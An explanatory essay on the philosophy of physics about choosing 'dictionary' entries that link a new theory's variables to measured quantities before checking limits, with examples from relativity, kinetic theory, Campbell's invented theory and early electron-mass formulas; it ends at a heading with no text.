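# Matching an unfamiliar theory's variables to known quantities before testing its limits

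## What has to be matched before a limit can be checked

A limit check tests whether a new theory reproduces an established law, at least approximately, as some parameter goes to zero or infinity. Relativistic mechanics should reduce to Newtonian mechanics at low speeds, and wave optics to ray optics at short wavelengths. Agreement justifies the continued use of the older law and counts in the new theory's favour. The check also rules out many candidate theories before anyone has collected new data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light gained acceptance partly because it recovered the predictions of the older optics. Chemists run similar checks on rate laws, and machine learning researchers run them on variables that a neural network has extracted from data.

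A limit can be checked only after someone has said which expressions in the new theory stand for known quantities such as mass, energy, temperature or concentration. The physicist Norman Campbell called a list of such statements a dictionary. Each entry in it matches one expression to one known quantity. Philosophers of science, following Ernest Nagel, more often speak of bridge laws, which are statements that connect a term of one theory with a term of another. When two theories share a vocabulary, the dictionary can still decide the result of the check, but it is easy to overlook because its entries seem to be statements like "energy is energy".

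### Kinetic energy at low speed

In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². In special relativity, the same body has total energy E = γmc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The factor γ equals 1 for a body at rest and grows with speed. In both formulas, m is the body's rest mass, although physicists have disputed whether "mass" means the same thing in both theories.

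Suppose the entry reads "kinetic energy is E". At a tenth of the speed of light, E is 1.00504 mc² and ½mv² is 0.00500 mc², so the relativistic value is about 200 times too large. At a hundredth of the speed of light, it is about 20,000 times too large. The ratio grows without bound as the body slows, because E approaches the constant mc² while ½mv² falls to zero, so special relativity fails the check under this entry.

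The expansion of γ in powers of v/c, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, begins 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴. Multiplying by mc² gives

E = mc² + ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

The first term is there even when the body stands still, and the second is Newton's. Subtracting the first leaves

E − mc² = ½mv² × [1 + ¾(v/c)² + …].

At v = 0.1c this is 0.00504 mc² against Newton's 0.00500 mc², a difference of about 0.75%. At 0.01c the difference is a hundred times smaller. So relativity passes, with the same equations and the same limit as before, because the entry for "kinetic energy" is now E − mc². (The encyclopedia keeps only the first term of the series and gives mc² as the classical counterpart of E. For momentum, γmv, that procedure yields Newton's mv. For energy it yields a constant that Newtonian mechanics has no use for.)

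Two facts justify subtracting mc² from the relativistic energy E. Newtonian mechanics uses only differences of energy, so its zero point can be set anywhere. And E − mc² is the work it takes to bring the body from rest to speed v, which an experimenter can recover as heat by stopping the body and warming a block of metal. That makes it an observable, a quantity with an agreed way of being measured that does not depend on the new theory. Without such reasons, this would be a tuned dictionary, one chosen or adjusted because it makes the limit check succeed. The limit alone can't justify the choice, because several expressions have the same limit. For example, p²/2m, where p is the relativistic momentum γmv, is about 1% above ½mv² at a tenth of the speed of light, and it too converges on ½mv² as the body slows.

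### Six choices in one comparison

The entry is the most visible choice in the example. There are at least six:

1. Which expression stands for which quantity. Here it is E − mc², where E and p²/2m were also candidates.
2. What scale and zero point the quantity has. Newton's kinetic energy vanishes for a body at rest, and E does not.
3. Which states to compare. The figures above set two bodies of equal speed side by side. For bodies of equal momentum, with p = 0.1mc, the relativistic kinetic energy lies 0.25% below the Newtonian value, where for equal speeds it lay 0.75% above.
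4. Which ratio goes to zero. This is the small parameter, here (v/c)².
5. What stays fixed meanwhile. Here it is the rest mass and the speed of light.
6. How close counts as agreement.

The small parameter has to be dimensionless, a pure number. A tenth of the speed of light is 0.1 in units where the speed of light is 1, and 30 million in metres per second, so "v is small" has no definite meaning without another speed for comparison. Batterman (2016), in *Notes to Intertheory Relations in Physics*, recommends (v/c)² for this reason. In practice, people state limits more loosely. The abstract of *Asymptotic Limiting Intertheoretic Relations*, also by Batterman, lists three standard limits, of which only the first uses a dimensionless parameter: (v/c)² → 0 for relativity, λ → 0 for the wavelength in optics, and ħ → 0 for Planck's constant in quantum mechanics. A wavelength is short in comparison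 with the object the light falls on, so the statement of the limit should include that comparison.

Planck's constant raises a further difficulty because it has the same value for every system. Rosaler, in *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation*, objects that a limit in which a constant of nature varies has no clear bearing on real bodies. Taken literally, such a limit can also give nonsense. Setting ħ to zero in the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, removes the term that describes change in time and leaves nothing resembling classical mechanics. The usual repair is to let the ratio ħ/S go to zero, where S is the "typical action" of the system, a quantity with the same units as ħ. But physicists often leave S unspecified, which makes it impossible to tell when ħ counts as small. Rosaler (2018), in *The Geometry of Reduction*, reports that Feintzeig and Fletcher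 defend varying the constant by reading it as a change of units, not as a claim that nature's constants could have been different. That reading may well answer the complaint about physical meaning, but it does not provide a way to match the theory's variables to known quantities.

Even a dimensionless ratio can be ambiguous. Rosaler (2013) points out in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* that the v in v/c may be the speed of a moving body or the relative speed of two observers, and restricting one does not restrict the other. In Newtonian physics, two observers in relative motion assign the same time to every event. In relativity, if their relative speed v is small, the time t′ of an event for one observer is related to the time t for the other by t′ ≈ t − vx/c², where x is the distance to the event. Rosaler's example is a relative speed of 5 miles per hour. For an event in the Andromeda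 galaxy, some 2.5 million light-years away, the vx/c² term is then nearly a week, although v/c is less than one part in a hundred million.

So the instruction "let v/c go to zero" is incomplete. If x/(vt) stays fixed, which limits x to distances that slow bodies could cover, the extra term shrinks relative to t as (v/c)² and Newton's common time returns. If the distances grow so that vx/(c²t) stays fixed, the extra term stays the same fraction of t, so the disagreement about time remains. A limit path consists of the small parameter and the quantities that stay fixed as it goes to zero. Two people who agree on the small parameter can still follow different limit paths and reach different laws.

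Agreement exactly at the limit is very weak evidence that two expressions match. Rosaler observes that special relativity with all velocities at zero is a theory in which nothing moves. E − mc² and ½mv² are both zero there, but so is 17mv². The right expression can be identified by comparing ratios as v approaches zero, since the ratio of E − mc² to ½mv² tends to 1, while its ratio to 17mv² tends to 1/34.

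How close the ratio must be to 1 depends on experiment. On Rosaler's rule, if the older law matches the real behaviour to within a margin δ and the new one must do at least as well, both lie within δ of the truth and so within 2δ of each other. If experiments had confirmed ½mv² to within 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, the two laws could differ by up to 1%, and relativity's 0.75% difference would be acceptable. If the experiments had been accurate to 0.1%, the limit would be 0.2% and relativity would fail with the same algebra. As an extreme case, Rosaler imagines a world in which Newton's laws hold exactly at all speeds. Relativity would be false there, even though its mathematical relation to Newtonian mechanics would be the same as it is here.

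A margin that is acceptable for one particle may also be too wide for many. The electrons in a wire drift at a fraction of a metre per second, and relativistic effects on any one of them are tiny. But in the frame of the moving electrons in one wire, relativistic contraction upsets the balance of positive and negative charge in a second wire, and over some 10²³ electrons the resulting force is easy to detect. Rosaler doubts that capping the number of particles would be a sensible remedy, since most objects that reliably behave in a Newtonian way contain very many.

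### Nagel, Nickles and Rosaler on reduction

Philosophers discuss these matters as questions about reduction, the relation in which one theory accounts for the success of another. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel set two formal conditions for cases where the laws to be recovered contain a term that the more basic theory lacks. The first, connectability, requires assumptions that relate whatever the missing term signifies to traits that the basic theory's theoretical terms already represent. The second, derivability, requires that all the laws to be recovered follow logically from the basic theory together with those assumptions. Nagel argued that connectability is necessary because, apart from trivial exceptions, a term can appear in the conclusion of a proof only if it also appears in the premises.

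Nagel's main example is the gas law. Mechanics, applied to a large number of molecules in a box, gives pV = 2E/3, where p is the pressure, V the volume and E now the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. The experimental law is pV = kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant for a given mass of gas. Temperature does not occur in the mechanics, so Nagel adds the postulate 2E/3 = kT, and the law follows. He acknowledges that comparing the two equations suggests this postulate.

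This looks like tuning, and Nagel saw the problem. If the gas law were the only law that followed, he wrote, physicists would probably give the result little weight, because the postulate would be an ad hoc assumption supported only by the law it helps to derive. The theory gained acceptance because other laws followed from it too. Physicists also became able to calculate the molecular energy from data on other properties, such as viscosity and heat flow, and so to check whether temperature is proportional to it. A held-out law is an established law that nobody used in choosing the dictionary and that is kept back to test it. Nagel doesn't use the term, but much of his case for the kinetic theory rests on laws of this kind.

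Strict derivability proved too strong a requirement. Galileo's law gives a falling body constant acceleration, whereas Newton's theory makes the acceleration increase slightly as the body nears the Earth. The two contradict each other, so only an approximation to Galileo's law can follow from Newton's theory. Nagel accepted approximations in 1970. Thomas Nickles went further in 1973 and argued that there are two kinds of reduction with different purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, Nagel's kind explains one theory by another and typically combines two descriptions of the same phenomena at different levels, such as heat and molecular motion. The other kind recovers an older theory from its successor by limits, approximations or similar operations. It helps physicists construct the new theory and shows why the old one succeeded.

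Nickles required that these operations make physical sense, but didn't say what that means. On the encyclopedia's reading, the theory reached in the limit should still describe realistic behaviour, so sending a constant of nature to zero, or the number of particles to infinity, needs a justification. This requirement is reasonable, but it constrains only how the limit is taken, not the dictionary that matches the two theories' variables. In a later definition by Patricia Palacios, which builds on Nickles's, the test is whether a quantity of the new theory tends to the "corresponding" quantity of the old. The result in the kinetic-energy example depended on which quantities were taken to correspond.

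Joshua Rosaler prefers to compare two models of a single physical system. He calls a function that takes each state of the more basic model to a state of the older one a bridge map. If both models run forward from matching states, the image of the basic model's trajectory under this map must stay within a set margin of the older model's trajectory for a set time. For a quantum particle, one such function takes the quantum state to its average position and average momentum. A bridge rule then names these two numbers the "position" and "momentum" of a classical particle. Whether a map with the required property exists is a mathematical fact about the two models that can be settled by calculation, while the choice of names is a convention. Similarly, it is a mathematical fact that E − mc² stays within 1% of ½mv² up to a tenth of the speed of light, but "kinetic energy" is a label we give it.

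Rosaler concludes that bridge maps are not physical hypotheses. Nagel had left the matter open, because the same postulate about temperature can be a convention in one presentation of the theory and a testable hypothesis in another. Rosaler's position is weakest when several maps meet the conditions. He concedes that it is then a matter of fact which of them represents the thing in the laboratory, but he sets the problem aside until someone produces an example. Slow relativistic bodies seem to provide a modest one. For any fixed margin of error, both mv and γmv can serve as Newton's momentum if the body is slow enough, and only measurements on faster bodies can show which of them a given instrument registers.

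### Failing a right theory and passing a wrong one

A limit check can fail a correct theory, as it does special relativity when the entry for kinetic energy is E, and it can easily pass a wrong one. Suppose an invented, false theory gives a moving body energy W = mv³/c. If the entry for kinetic energy is ½m(cW/m)^(2/3), the theory yields ½mv² exactly at every speed, whereas special relativity yields it only approximately, at low speeds.

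The trick depends on the allowed maps, the class of functions that a dictionary may use. If an entry may only rescale a quantity and shift its zero, the invented theory fails, because mv³/c shrinks faster than ½mv² and no constant factor can make up the difference. If any smooth function is allowed, every formula in which energy rises steadily with speed can pass, so the test can't distinguish between them. Rosaler faces the same problem with bridge maps. He forbids them to depend explicitly on time, since otherwise the map could absorb any difference between the two models' behaviour, and he requires them to respect the models' symmetries. He leaves open whether further restrictions are necessary. Critics of the "structuralist" account of reduction, which represents theories as classes of mathematical models, also complained that it allowed ad hoc links between unrelated theories. C. Ulises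 Moulines, one of its proponents, replied by requiring a one-to-one correspondence between the individuals that the two theories describe. That requirement would not rule out the invented theory, because every body in it corresponds to itself.

The invented theory can serve as a negative control, which is a theory known to be wrong or empty that goes through the same matching procedure to show whether it passes too. Here it does, so under such loose rules a pass for special relativity would be no evidence either. The two can be distinguished by a law that neither entry used, such as the conservation of total ½mv² when hard balls collide without loss. A theory that conserves the total of mv³/c does not in general conserve the total of ½mv², and for balls of unequal mass the discrepancy persists however slowly they move. Special relativity conserves the total of E, and the rest masses do not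 change in such a collision, so the total of E − mc² is conserved exactly. The total of p²/2m is conserved only approximately, which is a reason to prefer E − mc² that the low-speed limit could not provide.

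## Campbell's invented theory of 1920, which yields a true law by its dictionary alone

The false formula mv³/c passed its check because someone who already knew the answer could choose the entry for kinetic energy. Norman Campbell, an experimental physicist who had studied under J. J. Thomson at Cambridge, gave a simpler example of the same kind in *Physics: The Elements* (1920). He wanted to show that equations plus a dictionary do not amount to a theory, even when a true law follows from them.

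### Two variables and a piece of metal

Campbell divided the propositions of a theory into two groups. The first, the hypothesis, relates what he called ideas, which are quantities that no instrument measures directly. The second, the dictionary, connects ideas with concepts, the measurable quantities that occur in laws. Nicholas, in *Campbell, Norman Robert* (2018), gives the invented example. Its hypothesis consists of these statements:

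- u, v, w, … are independent variables.
- a and b are constants, whatever values those variables take.
- c and d are dependent variables, and c = d.

The dictionary has two entries:

- (c² + d²)a is the electrical resistance R of a particular piece of pure metal.
- cd/b is the absolute temperature T of the same piece.

Since d equals c, the first entry gives R = 2ac² and the second gives T = c²/b. Then R/T = 2ab, which is constant, so the resistance of the metal is proportional to its absolute temperature.

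The law that a metal's electrical resistance is proportional to its absolute temperature is true, or nearly true. A standard platinum thermometer with a resistance of 100 ohms at 0 °C has about 138.5 ohms at 100 °C, where strict proportionality would give 136.6. Many alloys depart much further from the law because their resistance hardly changes with temperature.

The hypothesis c = d contributes almost nothing to this result, because any fixed ratio between d and c gives the same law. If d = 3c, for example, then R = 10ac² and T = 3c²/b, so R/T is 10ab/3, another constant. If c = d is kept, the dictionary alone determines which law follows, and changing a single entry can give an incompatible one. If √(cd)/b stands for temperature, R/T² is constant, so resistance grows as the square of the temperature, which is badly wrong for platinum. If ac/d stands for resistance, R equals a at every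 temperature, which is roughly right for some alloys and wrong for pure metals.

The only way to find c is to measure the temperature, multiply it by b and take the square root. The second entry therefore defines c, which makes the first entry the law of resistance in different symbols. Of the constants, only the product 2ab can be measured (it is 0.366 ohms per kelvin for the platinum thermometer at 0 °C). A wire of the same metal and thickness but twice the length has twice the resistance, so a has to be doubled, but the hypothesis contains no length from which to calculate this change.

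Campbell compared this theory with the kinetic theory of gases, later Nagel's main example, which also has a hypothesis and a dictionary. In a cubic box of side l containing n molecules of mass m, a molecule moving at speed vₓ towards one wall bounces off and returns to it after 2l/vₓ. Each impact changes its momentum by 2mvₓ, so the average force on the wall is mvₓ²/l. Dividing by the area l² gives a pressure of mvₓ²/V, where V is the volume. Summing over all the molecules, which move equally in three directions, gives pV = nm⟨v²⟩/3, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed. If the dictionary makes temperature proportional to m⟨v²⟩, Boyle's law and Gay-Lussac's law both follow.

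The dictionary entry for pressure in this derivation has a source other than the gas laws. In a real box of small elastic balls, the average pressure on the walls would be nm⟨v²⟩/3V, and a gauge could measure it. Nicholas reports that Campbell matched this expression with the pressure of a gas for that reason. The temperature entry has weaker support of this kind, because a thermometer in a box of visible balls would not measure how fast they were moving.

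The two theories also differ in how they can be corrected. The first kinetic theory treated molecules as infinitely small, which conflicted with data on viscosity, the internal friction of a gas. Physicists then gave the molecules a diameter. Campbell considered this a natural extension of the old theory because elastic balls have a size, as Abrantes (2004) recounts in *Models and the Dynamics of Theories*. In the metal theory, a discrepancy such as platinum's 1.9 ohms provides no basis for choosing whether to amend c, d, a or b, because none of them represents anything in particular.

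### Campbell's demand for analogy

Campbell concluded that a theory needs a third component, an analogy. Its hypothesis must be analogous to laws known to hold for some other system, as the laws of the molecules are analogous to those of elastic balls. He wrote that analogies are "an utterly essential part of theories", and rejected the view that they only help a physicist to think of a theory and can be dropped afterwards. Buchdahl (1967), in *Campbell, Norman Robert (1880–1949)*, traces this to two premises. The first is that nobody can test a hypothesis directly, since its ideas have no measurements of their own. The second is that any set of laws follows from indefinitely many hypotheses, so a hypothesis is not set apart from the others by yielding the laws.

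Campbell had trouble with Fourier's theory of heat conduction. It consists of one equation, which relates the rate at which temperature changes at a point to the way temperature varies around it, and a dictionary that matches each symbol to its own measurable quantity, such as temperature, conductivity, density or specific heat. The equation is not analogous to a second system, such as a box of balls. If analogy is essential, Fourier's theory is no better than the one about c and d, which nobody would accept. According to Nicholas, Campbell first held that there must be some analogy between the equation and the laws derived from it, but later allowed that there might be none. He then attributed the value of such theories to their simplicity, which he admitted was as "personal and arbitrary" as analogy. But c = d is about as simple as an equation can be. The simplicity that makes Fourier's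 theory valuable must be the ease with which one equation covers many experimental results, for slabs of different materials and thicknesses, which is not a matter of taste.

Carl Hempel made a similar point in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He invented a rival theory of metals that does contain an analogy. Let f and g be two unspecified properties of a piece of metal, and k₁ and k₂ constants. (Hempel used other letters.) One equation sets a first quantity equal to k₁f/g, and the other sets a second quantity equal to k₂g/f. The dictionary matches the first quantity with resistance, R, and the second with 1/T. Multiplying the two equations gives R/T = k₁k₂, the same law as before. Each equation has the form of Ohm's law, in which current equals voltage divided by resistance. The theory is therefore analogous to a known law, but it explains no more than Campbell's did. Hempel's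 reason was that both theories yield only one experimental law, whereas a theory explains by showing how several laws follow from the same assumptions.

Abrantes answers that Hempel took analogy to be sameness of mathematical form, such as that between Ohm's law and Poiseuille's law for the flow of liquid through a pipe. Campbell meant more than this. He held that a valuable theory calls to mind ideas absent from the laws it explains, and that these ideas guide later changes to the theory. Mary Hesse, who developed Campbell's view in the 1950s and 1960s, separated formal analogies from material ones. In a material analogy, the two systems resemble each other in ways people can recognise before they have a theory, as an echo resembles a reflection in a mirror. Nothing about f and g resembles voltage or current. The ideal gas law in the form P = kT/V has the same mathematical form as Ohm's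 law, and Hempel could have used it equally well.

This reply defends Campbell against the counterexample, but it leaves his requirement hard to use. He called the discovery of a good analogy a brilliant idea "dictated by no rule". Richard Braithwaite, a critic of Hesse, pointed out that some analogies have led to useful extensions of a theory and others to dead ends.

Hempel's criterion is easier to apply, but counting laws is not enough. Anyone can add an entry to Campbell's dictionary that makes L₀ + g·cd the length of the wire, where L₀ and g are constants. The theory then implies that the wire lengthens in proportion to its temperature, which is approximately true of real metals over moderate ranges. It now yields two laws but is no better than before, because the second law came with its own entry. A theory should be judged by how many held-out laws follow from it, and by that measure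 Nagel's case for the kinetic theory was strong.

In 1968 Hugh Mellor made a point that weakens one of Campbell's premises. Campbell's ideas needed an analogy because they had no measurements of their own. Mellor argued, in a passage that Abrantes quotes, that whether a term counts as observational depends on how firmly it is embedded in a science's network of laws, and that the terms of a successful theory become part of the language in which scientists report observations. An idea could then stop needing an analogy. Campbell's own classification allowed for such a change. Buchdahl notes that for Campbell, Maxwell's theory joined the class in which every idea has its own dictionary entry only after Heinrich Hertz's experiments had demonstrated the displacement current. Campbell even held that "resistance" would have no meaning if Ohm's law were false. If so, resistance differs from c in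 degree rather than in kind, since resistance occurs in many laws and c in one.

Campbell identified a theory by its hypothesis and its analogy. On Abrantes's reading, Campbell did not strictly count a change in the dictionary as a change in the theory. Rudolf Carnap later took a similar view of adding new dictionary entries. This rule may suit an account of how theories grow, but it's a poor one for testing, because a theorist whose derivation fails can alter an entry, try again and claim to have tested the same theory throughout. In the metal example, the dictionary contains everything that bears on experiment, so the hypothesis and dictionary pass or fail a test together.

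### Newman's objection to Russell

Campbell's two dictionary entries are at least short formulas. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman showed the consequences of putting no restrictions on the entries, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or the relations are in themselves.

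Newman replied that a claim about structure alone has almost no content. One such claim might be that four things exist and some relation links them in a chain, the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth. A coin, a spoon, the Moon and Mount Everest satisfy this claim, because we can define a relation that holds only between the coin and the spoon, the spoon and the Moon, and the Moon and Everest.

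The general argument has the same form. Let a theory describe a set D whose members stand in a relation S. Take any collection with as many objects as D has members, and pair each member x of D with its own object f(x). Then define a relation S* that holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when S holds between x and y. The collection with S* has the same structure as D with S. The same procedure works for any number of relations. The claim is false only if the world contains too few objects.

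Newman considered the objection that S* is a mere list of pairs, whereas Russell meant genuine relations such as "causes" or "lies next to". But to say which relations are genuine is to say something beyond structure, and Russell had claimed that only structure was knowable. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman the same year. He added that he had been assuming all along some more direct knowledge of how perceptions and physical events are connected in space and time.

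A dictionary whose entries can take any form works like Newman's list. Suppose five samples of metal have known temperatures and a new theory assigns each of them a different value of some quantity q. A table that pairs each value of q with the right temperature can serve as the entry for temperature, and it matches perfectly whatever q is. The table has one adjustable number for every measurement, and it gives no temperature for a sixth sample. Banning tables and requiring each entry to be a smooth function, one without jumps or corners, is a much weaker restriction for motion than it looks.

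### A vibrating spring that moves uniformly

The relevant result is the straightening theorem, also called the flow-box theorem. It applies to systems whose state changes according to a smooth differential equation that does not depend explicitly on time. Near any state at which the system is not stationary, a smooth change of variables makes one variable grow at a constant rate while the others stay fixed, so that every motion in the new variables is uniform and in a straight line.

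The proof defines the new variables using a chosen surface, in the space of possible states, that the moving system crosses. Each nearby state lies on one trajectory, which crosses the surface at one place. The state's new variables are that place and the time the system takes to get from there to the state. As the system moves, the place stays the same and the time variable grows by one second every second.

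Consider a weight on a spring. Let x be its distance from the rest position and v its velocity, and let it pass through x = 0 at time zero. Then x = A sin ωt and v = Aω cos ωt, where A is the amplitude and ω, the angular frequency, measures how fast the spring oscillates. Dividing gives ωx/v = tan ωt. So arctan(ωx/v) equals ωt and grows steadily at the rate ω. For ω = 2 radians per second and an amplitude of 0.1 metres, the figures are these:

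| Time (s) | x (m) | v (m/s) | arctan(ωx/v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.184 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.072 | 0.139 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 1.2 |

The weight loses almost two thirds of its speed in this time, while the last column rises by 0.4 at every step. Now take the false theory that everything moves uniformly, and let its dictionary match "position" with arctan(ωx/v). The theory passes. (At the end of each swing v is zero and the arctangent jumps, but adding π there lets the count continue.)

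Near non-stationary states, a smooth dictionary can turn the motion of any system into that of any other with the same number of variables. Both can be straightened into the same uniform motion, so the dictionary can translate the first system into uniform motion and then into the second. The motion of the spring can be turned into that of a falling stone in this way. A corresponding theorem holds for matching neural networks to algorithms.

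The entry fails for a second spring because it contains ω. For a spring with ω = 3 radians per second, arctan(2x/v) does not grow steadily, because its rate varies between 2 and 4.5 per second during each swing. The 2 has to be replaced by each spring's own ω, in this case 3. But ω² is the stiffness of the spring divided by the mass of the weight, so whoever writes the entry must already know the law of the spring. The resulting "position" is a clock reading multiplied by ω. Changing the amplitude would not have revealed the problem, since A does not occur in the entry and a swing of 0.2 metres fits as well as one of 0.1.

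Position is an observable, and the dictionary's entry for it, arctan(ωx/v), also disagrees with ruler measurements. The weight passes the 5-centimetre mark twice in a cycle, going out at 0.173 metres per second and coming back at the same speed. Its new "position" is 0.52 the first time and, with π added, 2.62 the second. Two weights on identical springs, one going out and the other coming back, could touch at that mark and still have "positions" 2.1 apart. Physicists use the same quantity, called the angle variable, to simplify problems about orbits and vibrations. It does no harm there because they don't treat it as a distance.

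The theorem's restrictions provide two more tests. First, it holds only near a given state. This spring is back where it started after 3.14 seconds, but a body in uniform motion never returns to its starting point. Second, the theorem excludes stationary states. A weight hanging still has x = 0 and v = 0, so ωx/v is undefined and the false theory gives the weight no position. Neither test would help if the data covered only half a second of a moving spring. Allowing only maps that are linear in x and v would exclude the arctangent even then.

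### Ad hoc links between unrelated theories

Philosophers who tried to define reduction ran into the same freedom. Kenneth Schaffner in 1967 and Moulines in 1984 both complained about ad hoc links. The structuralist account is open to this complaint because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its original version did not specify what kind of function could link the two domains. In the spring example, a function that maps each pair of x and v to an amplitude and an arctangent turns every short stretch of a vibration into a stretch of uniform motion, and this account would give little reason to deny that the result is a reduction.

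Moulines's one-to-one requirement is no more help here than it was against mv³/c. It doesn't rule out Newman's case either, because Newman's argument starts from a one-to-one correspondence and builds the rest of the structure on it. The requirement may even be a problem for the kinetic theory, where one body of gas corresponds to an enormous number of molecules, unless the whole collection counts as a single individual.

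John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1956 to do without links between the two theories' terms. Their account mainly required that the new theory explain every observation the old one did, and that it have greater systematic power, meaning that it predicts a wide range of phenomena from few data. The second condition excludes Campbell's metal theory, which predicts exactly as much as the law of resistance. Critics still found the account too weak because, with nothing to connect the structure of the two theories, it doesn't explain why the old one had worked.

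One condition in Schaffner's own definition is more useful against tuned dictionaries. The new theory must yield a corrected version of the old one, and this version must predict more accurately in almost all cases and show where the old theory went wrong and why it did as well as it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from optics. Arnold Sommerfeld started from Maxwell's equations and derived modified versions of Fresnel's laws for the strength of reflected and refracted light, which stay very close to the originals. Schaffner also required a "strong analogy" between the old theory and its corrected version, but Sahotra Sarkar objected that this phrase is too vague to define anything, much as critics had said of Campbell's analogy.

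The demand that a theory correct the known law is less vague. Campbell's theory reproduces the law of resistance without correcting its error, which is 1.4% for platinum at 100 °C. A more elaborate dictionary entry could remove that error, but only after someone had measured it.

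## The mass of a fast electron, 1905 to 1908

Fifteen years before Campbell made up his theory of metals to prove a point, the choice of dictionary mattered in a serious theory. Albert Einstein's first paper on special relativity, published in 1905, ends with formulas for the mass of a moving electron. Mass is the ratio of a force to the acceleration it produces, so the formulas depend on where and how one measures the force and the acceleration. Einstein's choice was unusual, and one of his two masses differs from the later standard formula, though both versions predict the same motion for the electron.

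### Einstein's force and Planck's

Einstein considered an electron moving through a laboratory at speed v and pushed by an electric field. He applied Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, in the frame of reference where the electron is momentarily at rest, so its mass there is the rest mass m. He then converted the acceleration to the laboratory frame. Distances at right angles to the motion are the same in both frames, but a time interval in the electron's frame is shorter by the factor γ. Calculating an acceleration means dividing by time twice, so for a sideways push the acceleration in the electron's frame is γ² times the laboratory value. For a push along the motion, distances differ by a further factor of γ, and the ratio is γ³.

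Einstein used the force as a spring balance moving with the electron would measure it, without converting it to the laboratory frame. Dividing this force by the acceleration measured in the laboratory gives γ³m when the force acts along the motion, which he called the longitudinal mass, and γ²m when it acts across the motion, which he called the transverse mass. He knew that other definitions of force and acceleration would give other masses, and concluded that one must "proceed with great caution when comparing different theories of the motion of the electron".

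In March 1906 Max Planck adopted a different definition, rearranging the equations of motion so that the electric and magnetic force measured in the laboratory equals the rate of change of γmv. This makes γmv the momentum and keeps Newton's rule that force is the rate of change of momentum. Janssen and Mecklenburg (2004), in *Electromagnetic Models of the Electron*, show how the two masses follow from any formula for momentum P. A force along the motion changes only the size of P, so the longitudinal mass is dP/dv. A force across the motion changes only the direction of P, so the transverse mass is P/v. Newton's P = mv makes both equal to m, and Planck's P = γmv makes them γ³m and γm. Planck's transverse mass is smaller than Einstein's because a sideways force is weaker by a factor of γ in the laboratory than in the electron's frame, while a force along the motion is the same in both.

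In multiples of the rest mass, the values are:

| Mass | Formula | At v = 0.1c | At v = 0.8c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal, Einstein and Planck | γ³m | 1.015 | 4.63 |
| Transverse, Einstein | γ²m | 1.010 | 2.78 |
| Transverse, Planck | γm | 1.005 | 1.67 |

A fourth possibility is to measure both the force and the acceleration in the electron's frame, which gives a mass of m at every speed and in every direction.

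All of these tend to m as the electron slows down, so checking that limit can't distinguish them. The two transverse masses differ at order (v/c)², since γ² begins 1 + (v/c)² and γ begins 1 + ½(v/c)². The case for Planck's definition comes from collisions. With his definition, two colliding bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, and the total of γmv is conserved. With Einstein's, the sideways forces are unequal if the two bodies have different speeds. Einstein adopted Planck's definition in a review article of 1907. A note in the 1913 reprint of the original paper calls the old definition disadvantageous and recommends one that gives the laws of momentum and energy their simplest form.

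Potters (2019), in *Heuristics versus Norms*, calls Einstein's use of the Newtonian force law a mistake. That seems too harsh, because Einstein's equations of motion were correct. In a sideways electric field of strength F, an electron with charge e and rest mass m feels a force eF in the laboratory and γeF in its own frame. Einstein divided γeF by a mass of γ²m, and Planck divided eF by a mass of γm, so both got the same acceleration. The definitions of mass and force have to change together, because combining Einstein's mass with Planck's force would make the predicted acceleration too small by a factor of γ, or 1.67 at 0.8c.

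### Three models of the electron

Physicists wanted the formula for the electron's mass because they hoped to learn what an electron is. A moving charge has to push against its own electromagnetic field, which makes it harder to accelerate, and this effect depends on the speed and shape of the charge. Max Abraham, who introduced the terms "longitudinal mass" and "transverse mass", treated the electron as a rigid sphere. Hendrik Lorentz supposed that it contracts in the direction of motion. Alfred Bucherer, and independently Paul Langevin, proposed that it contracts in that direction and widens in the others, so its volume stays constant.

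Lorentz's electron has the same two masses as Planck's version of relativity, a longitudinal mass of γ³m and a transverse mass of γm. Einstein had needed no model of the electron, since he treated it as a point with a charge. Potters notes that Einstein's derivation holds for any body that carries an arbitrarily small charge. In the constant-volume model, the transverse mass is γ^(2/3)m. Abraham's formula for the transverse mass is longer and begins m[1 + ⅖(v/c)² + …].

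These three theories give conflicting accounts of nature, so at most one can be right, but all three pass the low-speed check. Their transverse masses also differ less from one another than Einstein's does from Planck's. At low speeds, the transverse mass in relativity, with Planck's definition, differs from Abraham's by a tenth of (v/c)², while the two definitions within relativity differ by half of (v/c)². Anyone who compared Einstein's γ²m with Abraham's transverse mass would have been seeing mainly a difference in definitions.

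Deflections do not have this problem. Suppose an electron at 0.8c travels 5 centimetres through a sideways electric field of a million volts per metre. The predictions are:

| Theory | Transverse mass | Deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, constant mass | 1.00 m | 3.8 mm |
| Bucherer, constant volume | 1.41 m | 2.7 mm |
| Abraham, rigid sphere | 1.47 m | 2.6 mm |
| Relativity, Planck's force | 1.67 m | 2.3 mm |
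| Relativity, Einstein's force | 2.78 m | 2.3 mm |

Einstein's and Planck's definitions give different masses but the same deflection, whereas the rival theories give different deflections. One can measure a deflection with a ruler without first deciding what "force" or "mass" means. All the rival theories used the same field values and the same law for the force a field exerts on a charge, so an error in either would affect every prediction.

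Physicists could also test a model from its definitions alone, by calculating the longitudinal mass from both the electron's energy and its momentum and checking that the results agreed. For Lorentz's electron they did not. Abraham pointed out that this electron would need a non-electromagnetic force to hold it together, and Henri Poincaré supplied one in the form of a pressure. Abraham's objection was useful, but passing the test proves little, because Janssen and Mecklenburg note that the two calculations also agree for Newtonian mechanics and for the constant-volume electron, which does not obey relativity.

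### Kaufmann's photographic plates

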